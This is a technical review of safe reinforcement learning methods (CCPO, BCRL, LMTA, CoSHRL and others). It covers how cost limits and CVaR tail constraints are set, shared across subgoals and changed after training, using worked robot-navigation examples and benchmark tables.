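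The safety layer also needs a cost that changes smoothly, such as one based on the distance to a wall. It cannot learn from a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. Gorbov and colleagues therefore had to compare ITES and Safe HIRO on a driving task with a smooth cost. ITES earned a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO earned 216. Safe HIRO was safer by the benchmark's own score, which rewards distance from the walls, but ITES also stayed out of the dangerous zone.

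HiSaRL relies on a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far a system is from where it should be. If every action makes the measure smaller, the system can't drift away. The upper level plans a safe and efficient path, and the lower level uses the function to keep the robot safe while it follows the path. This gives much stronger assurance than a penalty in training, but it usually requires knowing how the robot moves. A related planner, Lyapunov-RRT, also needs the true positions of the obstacles, which is why Gorbov and colleagues left it out of their ITES tests.

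In simulated car navigation, SG-Safe reached the goal in 90% of episodes and collided in 3%. The Lyapunov-RRT planner reached the goal in 34% and collided in 51%, even though it had full information about its surroundings. It also spent 10 to 30 seconds planning per episode, whereas SG-Safe's learned upper level needs no search. The best flat method succeeded in at most 36% of episodes. On Safety Gym tasks, SG-Safe succeeded in 87% of episodes and collided in 3%, while the best flat method succeeded in 40% and collided in 5%.

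Even a 3% collision rate can violate a tail-risk limit. If each collision counts as a cost of 100, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is at least 30.

### Learning how much to give each subgoal

None of these methods learns to divide up the limit. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026) trained an upper level to divide up a limited resource instead of a safety cost. In one of their tasks, the agent spreads a message through a network of 500 people but may contact only a fixed number of them directly. In the other, it plans a route over several days on a map with 500 places, within a fixed travel budget. Chance affects both how far the message spreads and how the trips turn out.

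The LMTA method makes each upper-level decision in two stages. A tree search first compares sequences of subgoals and picks one. The subgoals are learned vectors with no preset meaning, but in the route task some came to represent dense clusters of places. A separate network then takes the current situation and the chosen subgoal as input and outputs how much of the remaining budget to assign. The lower level acts until it finishes the subgoal or uses up its share.

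Choosing the share after the subgoal keeps the search small. With 20 subgoals and 50 possible shares, the search compares 20 options at each decision instead of 1,000, which addresses Pankayaraj and Varakantham's first objection. However, the search can't compare attempts at the same subgoal with a small share and a large share, because it evaluates each subgoal only by its average result under the shares the network tends to assign.

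The network learns from the reward earned during the subgoal plus the estimated value of the situation afterwards, so it accounts for what the spent budget could have earned later. For example, with 10 units of budget left, spending 6 might earn 12 now and leave a situation worth 5, for a total of 17. Spending 3 might earn 9 and leave a situation worth 10, for a total of 19, so the network learns to assign the subgoal 3 units.

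Wang and colleagues built the method up in stages and measured the reward at each stage, with a budget of 70 and ten training runs per entry.

| Version | Message task | Route task |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level assigns only a budget | 301.5 | 13.0 |
| Adds a planner and subgoals, budget ignores the subgoal | 309.5 | 17.0 |
| Budget depends on the subgoal | 314.7 | 22.8 |
| Full method | 324.2 | 31.6 |

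Matching the budget to the subgoal raised the reward by a third in the route task but by less than 2% in the message task, which is about one standard error. This difference makes sense if places to visit vary more in what they require than people to contact do. The rest of the improvement comes from a better model of how long each subgoal takes.

The budget-only version resembles WS-option, an earlier method that sets how much of the budget the lower level can use but not what to use it for. In the route task with ten decision stages, WS-option did worse than a flat agent at all three budgets tested, and it received less reward with a budget of 70 than with 50. A hierarchy that divides the budget into shares can therefore do worse than a flat agent if it doesn't specify what each share is for.

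A safety limit is harder to share than these budgets. With a budget, the agent decides how much of the resource it uses, and the lower level stops when its share runs out. The total can therefore never exceed the budget, and there is no tail to control. A robot in the middle of a slippery patch can't stop incurring cost when its share runs out, because it still has to drive out, and how many steps that takes depends partly on chance.

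LMTA's lower level also receives the subgoal without being told how much the upper level has allocated to it. It acts as well as it can and stops when the allocation runs out. This works for contacts and travel, where the agent can use each unit well without knowing how many remain. But the charging robot would have to know its allocation before it entered the slippery patch, because that is when it chooses between the shortcut and the detour.

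## Changing the limit after training

The right limit can change once an agent is in use. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose limit can be looser on an empty highway than in a crowded city. Most of the agents described so far would need retraining for each limit.

### Why one multiplier fits one limit

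Suppose the charging robot's fastest route takes 100 steps and crosses four slippery patches, each with a cost of 5. The detours around the patches add 1, 3, 10 and 40 steps. It makes sense to take the short detours first.

| Patches avoided | Cost | Steps | Extra steps per unit of cost saved by the last detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 101 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 104 | 0.6 |
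| 3 | 5 | 114 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 154 | 8 |

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts against extra steps. When $\lambda$ is 1, the robot takes every detour that adds less than one step per unit of cost saved, so it avoids two patches and incurs a cost of 10. Any $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 2 has the same result. Training under a limit of 10 settles on a $\lambda$ in this range and produces a policy that follows this route. The policy does not take the limit or $\lambda$ as an input, so the robot keeps to the same route if the designer later changes the limit. It still incurs a cost of 10 if the limit is lowered to 5, and it still takes two detours it no longer needs if the limit is raised to 20.

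A designer could train policies for a few limits and choose between two of them with a coin toss before each crossing. Mixing policies with costs of 5 and 15 gives a mean cost of 10, but crossings take 107.5 steps on average instead of 104. This does not work for a tail limit, because half of the crossings cost 15, which makes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ equal to 15.

### Giving the policy its limit

Yao and colleagues' method, CCPO (constraint-conditioned policy optimization), trains one policy $\pi(a \mid s, K)$ that takes the limit as an input. The hard part is predicting reward and cost under limits for which the agent has collected no data. CCPO therefore splits each critic into two sets of learned features:

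$$Q(s,a \mid K) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(K).$$

The vector $\psi$ describes the state and action, and $z$ describes the limit $K$. As a toy example, let $z(K) = (1, K)$, and let $\psi = (1, 0.1)$ for some state and action. The predicted cost is then 3 at a limit of 20 and 5 at a limit of 40. The formula also predicts a cost of 4 at a limit of 30, without any data from that limit.

CCPO then computes an improved action distribution for each limit:

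$$q(a \mid s,K) \propto \pi(a \mid s,K)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid K) - \lambda_K\,Q_c(s,a \mid K)}{\eta_K}\right).$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost critics, $\lambda_K$ is the penalty per unit of cost, and $\eta_K$ keeps the new distribution close to the old policy. CCPO finds $\lambda_K$ and $\eta_K$ by solving a small convex optimisation problem. It can do this for any limit, so each limit gets its own penalty. Suppose a shortcut has a reward of −10 and a cost of 3, a detour has a reward of −14 and no cost, the old policy picks each half the time, and $\eta_K = 1$. The new distribution picks the shortcut with probability 98% at $\lambda_K = 0$ and 12% at $\lambda_K = 2$. An expected cost of 1.5 requires $\lambda_K = 4/3$, which makes the two equally likely. CCPO then trains the policy network to imitate these distributions across many limits, including ones the agent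 never used when collecting data.

The theory rests on two assumptions. The split into $\psi$ and $z$ must be exact, and each component of $z$ must be a polynomial of degree $p$ in the limit, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. If the $N$ training limits divide an interval evenly, then for any limit $K$ in that interval, with a chosen level of confidence,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] - K \ \le\ \frac{u\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\sqrt{\sigma^2 G^2 M},$$

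where $C$ is the discounted cost, $M$ is the number of features, $G$ bounds their size, and $u$ is the normal quantile for the confidence level. $B$ and $\beta$ depend only on the degree $p$. The error of each critic has a bound of the same form. More training limits shrink the bound, and they shrink it faster when $p$ is higher.

The polynomial assumption is the most worrying one. In the patch example, tightening the limit from 15 to 10 adds 3 steps, but tightening it from 5 to 0 adds 40. A smooth curve fitted to the looser limits would badly underestimate how many steps the strictest limit adds.

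Yao and colleagues trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 limits from 10 to 70. In the Circle tasks, the robot drives in a circle wider than the permitted region, and in the Run tasks, it runs between two boundaries under a speed limit. They compared CCPO with a version of SAC-Lagrangian that takes the limit as an extra input, and with a blend of the two TRPO-Lagrangian policies trained at the nearest limits. The table covers the ten limits not used in training. "Excess" is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit.

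| Task | CCPO: reward | CCPO: excess | Plain input: reward | Plain input: excess | Blend: reward | Blend: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 699 | 0.8 | 767 | 6.3 | 699 | 5.6 |
| Car-Circle | 402 | 1.5 | 331 | 12.7 | 461 | 9.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 626 | 0.5 | 699 | 15.0 | 292 | 7.2 |
| Drone-Run | 456 | 0.3 | 355 | 10.0 | 464 | 60.4 |
| Ant-Run | 660 | 3.3 | 626 | 7.8 | 605 | 0.0 |

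CCPO had the smallest excess of the three on every task except Ant-Run, where the blend almost never exceeded the limit and lost only 8% of the reward. The split critics matter most on the harder tasks. Without them, the excess on Drone-Circle, averaged across all 13 limits, rose from 0.3 to 8.7 and reward fell by a third, while the excess on Ball-Circle hardly changed. Four of the tested limits (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the range used in training, but the averages combine them with the easier limits inside that range.

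CCPO limits only the mean, but its results can also be used to bound the tail. With $\nu = K$, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that CVaR is at most $K$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the average excess over $K$. If Yao and colleagues took the excess of each episode before averaging, as their formula is written, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ was on average at most 5 above the limit on Drone-Circle and at most 33 above it on Ant-Run.

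### Giving the policy its remaining budget

A policy that receives only $K$ as input acts the same way however much cost the episode has already accumulated. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its policy the total cost still to come, and the policy adapts to a new budget without any change to its weights. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) instead uses the remaining budget to decide which actions are still safe.

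Their method, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability), begins by ignoring reward. It learns $Q^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$, the lowest value of $Q^*$ over all actions in that state. With a remaining budget $b$, the safe actions are

$$A(s,b) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) \le b\}.$$

If a shortcut leads to a cost of at least 4 and a detour leads to no cost, a robot with a budget of 5 may take either route, but one with a budget of 3 must take the detour. The agent then maximises reward within the safe set, with no multiplier to tune.

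The budget has to change as the agent moves. When nothing is random, the agent can subtract each cost from its budget and, if costs are discounted, divide the result by $\gamma$. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in this case, restricting a deterministic policy to safe actions is equivalent to enforcing the limit.

Randomness breaks this rule. Suppose a robot with a budget of 5 heads for a lift, at no cost so far. If the lift works, the rest of the crossing can be free. If it is broken, which happens half the time, the rest costs at least 8. Heading for the lift has an expected cost of 4, so it counts as safe. But a robot that finds the lift broken still has a budget of 5, and no action fits. Brahmanage and Kumar's soft update avoids this:

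$$b' = V^*(s') + \frac{b - Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the new budget is $8 + 1 = 9$ if the lift is broken and $0 + 1 = 1$ if it works, so the average is still 5. Any policy restricted to safe actions under this update provably keeps its expected discounted cost within $K$, provided $K$ is at least the average of $V^*$ over starting states.

The soft update adjusts the budget in the wrong direction for a tail limit, because it increases the robot's budget after bad luck. In the lift example, half of the crossings may incur a cost of 9 under a limit of 5, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ can be 9. To control the tail, the budget has to shrink after a costly stretch.

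BCRL learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, which suits tasks where trial and error is too dangerous.

1. Learn $Q^*$ and $V^*$ from the recorded costs. An asymmetric loss pulls the estimate of $V^*$ towards the cheapest actions in the data, so the algorithm never has to evaluate an action that nobody recorded.
2. Give each recorded step a random budget between $Q^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible one, and compute the next budget from the update rule. Every step is safe at some budget, so the method discards no data.
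3. Train an ordinary offline algorithm on these extended steps to maximise reward.

The finished policy tends to choose safe actions because it imitates steps that were safe at the given budget. It does not check $Q^*$ before it acts.

In the test episodes the budget also follows another formula. With $H$ steps in an episode and a cost of $C_t$ after $t$ steps, the policy receives

$$b_t = \frac{K - C_t}{H - t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma}.$$

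This spreads what is left of the limit evenly over the remaining steps. The budget shrinks after a high-cost stretch, which is better for the tail, but the theorem does not cover this method. The method also handles concentrated costs badly. With $K = 40$, 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the initial budget is about 4. A strip of slippery floor that takes ten steps to cross has a discounted cost of 9.6, so it appears to exceed the budget even though crossing it would use only a quarter of the total limit.

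Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 simulated tasks, each at three limits, with a single policy for all three limits. The table compares it with two other adjustable methods, CAPS and CDT. CAPS switches between several policies according to the remaining budget, and CDT feeds a target cost to a transformer network. Reward is scaled so that about 1 is the best in the data, and cost is shown as a multiple of the limit.

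| Tasks | BCRL: reward | BCRL: cost | CAPS: reward | CAPS: cost | CDT: reward | CDT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (21) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Bullet Gym (8) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Driving (9) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, but its reward was clearly higher than CAPS's only on the driving tasks. These are averages over limits as well as episodes, so low costs at loose limits can offset a violation at a strict one. On PointButton1, cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10. Costs can't be negative, so at least one of the averaged values must have been more than five times the limit. BCRL's reward on that task was close to zero, at 0.07.

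This method depends on an accurate $Q^*$. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the cost critic at 20% of the usual number of steps, cost on a circle task rose from 0.50 to 2.79 times the limit. They call the effect minor, which is true of some of the tasks but not this one. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for this dependence in a related method, where the safety margin shrinks by the largest prediction error per step times the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.01 uses up a margin of 10.

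BCRL was also trained on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In simulated congested traffic, it reached its destination in 88% of episodes. It was within 555 metres of another vessel 26% of the time, compared with 30% for the human captains. The other ships followed their recorded tracks and could not react to it.

### Planning again with a new limit

CoSHRL, by Lu and colleagues, doesn't need the limit as an input because its lower level never uses it. Changing $K$ or $\alpha$ only requires running the waypoint search again.

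| | CCPO | BCRL | CoSHRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training for a new limit | No | No | No |
| Work when the agent runs | One network call per step | One network call per step and a budget formula | A new search for each limit, then one network call per step |
| Limits outside the range | No guarantee beyond the chosen interval | Budgets below $Q^*$ never occur in training | No trained range, but the hop costs must be accurate |
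| Type of limit | Mean | Mean | Mean or CVaR |

CCPO needs more computation for training than Lagrangian methods because it solves a convex problem at every update. BCRL trained in 7 to 18 minutes per task, while some competitors took two to three hours.

If no policy can meet the limit, CCPO and BCRL still return an action, whereas CoSHRL's search returns no route, which alerts the operator. However, the search can also miss routes that exist. Lowering $K$ in CoSHRL changes only the robot's route, not how carefully it drives.

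### How return depends on the limit

An adjustable agent makes it easy to see how much each limit reduces reward, which varies greatly between tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) mainly study agents that infer a safety constraint from comparisons between episodes, but they also trained PPO-Lagrangian on the true costs as a reference. They first used limits suited to each task and then a uniform limit of 20 on mean cost.

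| Task | Original limit | Return | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 | 2.6 |

Quadrupling the limit raised the running robots' return by at most 7%. Cutting the limit roughly in half reduced return by 62% on Push and 71% on Button. The other three methods achieved returns of no more than about 2 on either task, and Li and colleagues report that returns near zero made the methods indistinguishable.

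The paper presents the experiment as evidence that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible, but the results suggest a milder effect. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit of 20 on both tasks, with mean costs of 19.8 and 18.5, and still earned some reward. One of the other methods had a negative return on Button even at the original limit, but its cost there was only 4.3, so the limit did not cause its poor return.

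A tail limit of 20 would be much stricter. On PointButton1, Tetteh and Fleming's agents had tail costs 2.9 to 4.5 times their mean costs. If those ratios held under stricter limits, keeping CVaR at 20 would require a mean cost of about 4 to 7.

The patch example shows why the curve of return against the limit can be flat in one place and steep in another. Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 adds only 4 steps, because the robot can take the short detours, but lowering it from 5 to 0 adds 40. Above 20 the curve is flat, since the fastest route already meets the limit. With speed limits, the curve stays flat over a wide range, while in Push and Button the short detours probably run out early as the limit falls. Under a mean limit, the slope of the best possible curve is the Lagrange multiplier.

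The curve can also jump under a tail limit. Suppose a dry route takes 40 steps, a slippery one takes 20 steps but always incurs a cost of 10, and the robot may pick one at random before it sets off. The table gives the lowest average number of steps.

| Limit | Limit on the mean | Limit on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 39 |
| 9 | 22 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

Under the mean limit, the robot can use the slippery route a little more often each time the limit rises. Under the tail limit, it can use that route in fewer than 10% of crossings until the limit reaches 10, and then in all of them, because CVaR is 10 whether the robot takes the slippery route in 10% of crossings or in every one. Lowering the tail limit here by 1%, from 10 to 9.9, therefore reduces the robot's speed by almost half.

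Training can also produce breaks that are not in the best possible curve, because a run that gets stuck in a poor policy falls far below it. One run per limit is not enough to tell these breaks from breaks in the best possible curve itself.

### Limits below the least achievable cost

Suppose the last patch has no detour, so every crossing costs at least 5, and the limit is 4. The robot must then stay in the first room in some or all episodes. It may cross in at most 80% of episodes under a mean limit, at most 8% under a CVaR limit at $\alpha = 0.1$, and none under a limit that applies to every episode.

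In training, detours can't bring the cost below 5, so the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty for crossing exceeds the reward, and the robot learns to stand still. Its cost drops to 0 and the multiplier slowly falls, but by then the robot may no longer be collecting any experience of reaching the dock. If the robot starts on slippery floor, even standing still may exceed the limit. The multiplier then rises without end, and the reward stops affecting what the robot learns.

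Brahmanage and Kumar tested a small grid world where the agent's moves sometimes went wrong. When too many did, no policy could meet the budget, and an exact solver reported that no solution existed. Their condition that $K$ be at least the average of $V^*$ is a useful check before training. But $V^*$ is the lowest cost of any behaviour, and for most robots doing nothing has the lowest cost. To find the lowest limit at which the robot can still do its task, the designer has to add a large cost for missing the goal or consider only policies that reach it.

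### Tracing the curve before choosing K and α

Two training runs give the ends of the curve. One trains an agent without a limit, and any limit above that agent's cost has no effect. The other trains an agent only to reach the goal at the lowest possible cost, and the task is impossible under any limit below that cost.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and took as its maximum the largest one up to which return stayed above 75% of its level without a penalty. In CarGoal, where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards, no value met this criterion, not even 0.3. This suggests that return drops steeply as the multiplier rises, which a designer would want to know before promising a strict limit.

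A sweep of penalty weights can skip parts of the curve. In the patch example, weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 give costs of 15, 10, 5 and 0, but the two-route robot can choose a mixture only at the one weight that makes both routes equally good. Training at several values of $K$ covers such gaps. With CoSHRL the designer can repeat the search at many limits, and with CCPO the designer can run one policy at each limit, although both curves then include the errors of the learned critics.

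The designer should save the cost of every episode, not just the averages. Sorting the costs from one set of test episodes gives CVaR at every $\alpha$, so the designer can evaluate each policy under different definitions of the tail without running more tests.

Lowering $\alpha$ and lowering $K$ both make the constraint stricter, but they can rule out different policies. In the doorway example, the slippery route costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while the detour always costs 12. Setting $K = 12$ and $\alpha = 1$ allows both routes.

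| Change | Slippery route: CVaR | Detour: CVaR | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($K = 12$, $\alpha = 1$) | 10 | 12 | Both |
| Lower $K$ to 11 | 10 | 12 | Slippery route only |
| Lower $\alpha$ to 0.5 | 20 | 12 | Detour only |

If the designer is worried about rare disasters, lowering a limit on the mean can therefore make things worse. It is sensible to choose $\alpha$ first, based on how rare bad episodes must be to be acceptable, and then read $K$ off the curve for that $\alpha$. A very small $\alpha$ requires many more episodes, and $\alpha$ is harder to change later than $K$. CCPO and BCRL accept a new $K$ as an input but not a new $\alpha$, while CoSHRL can search again with a new value of either.
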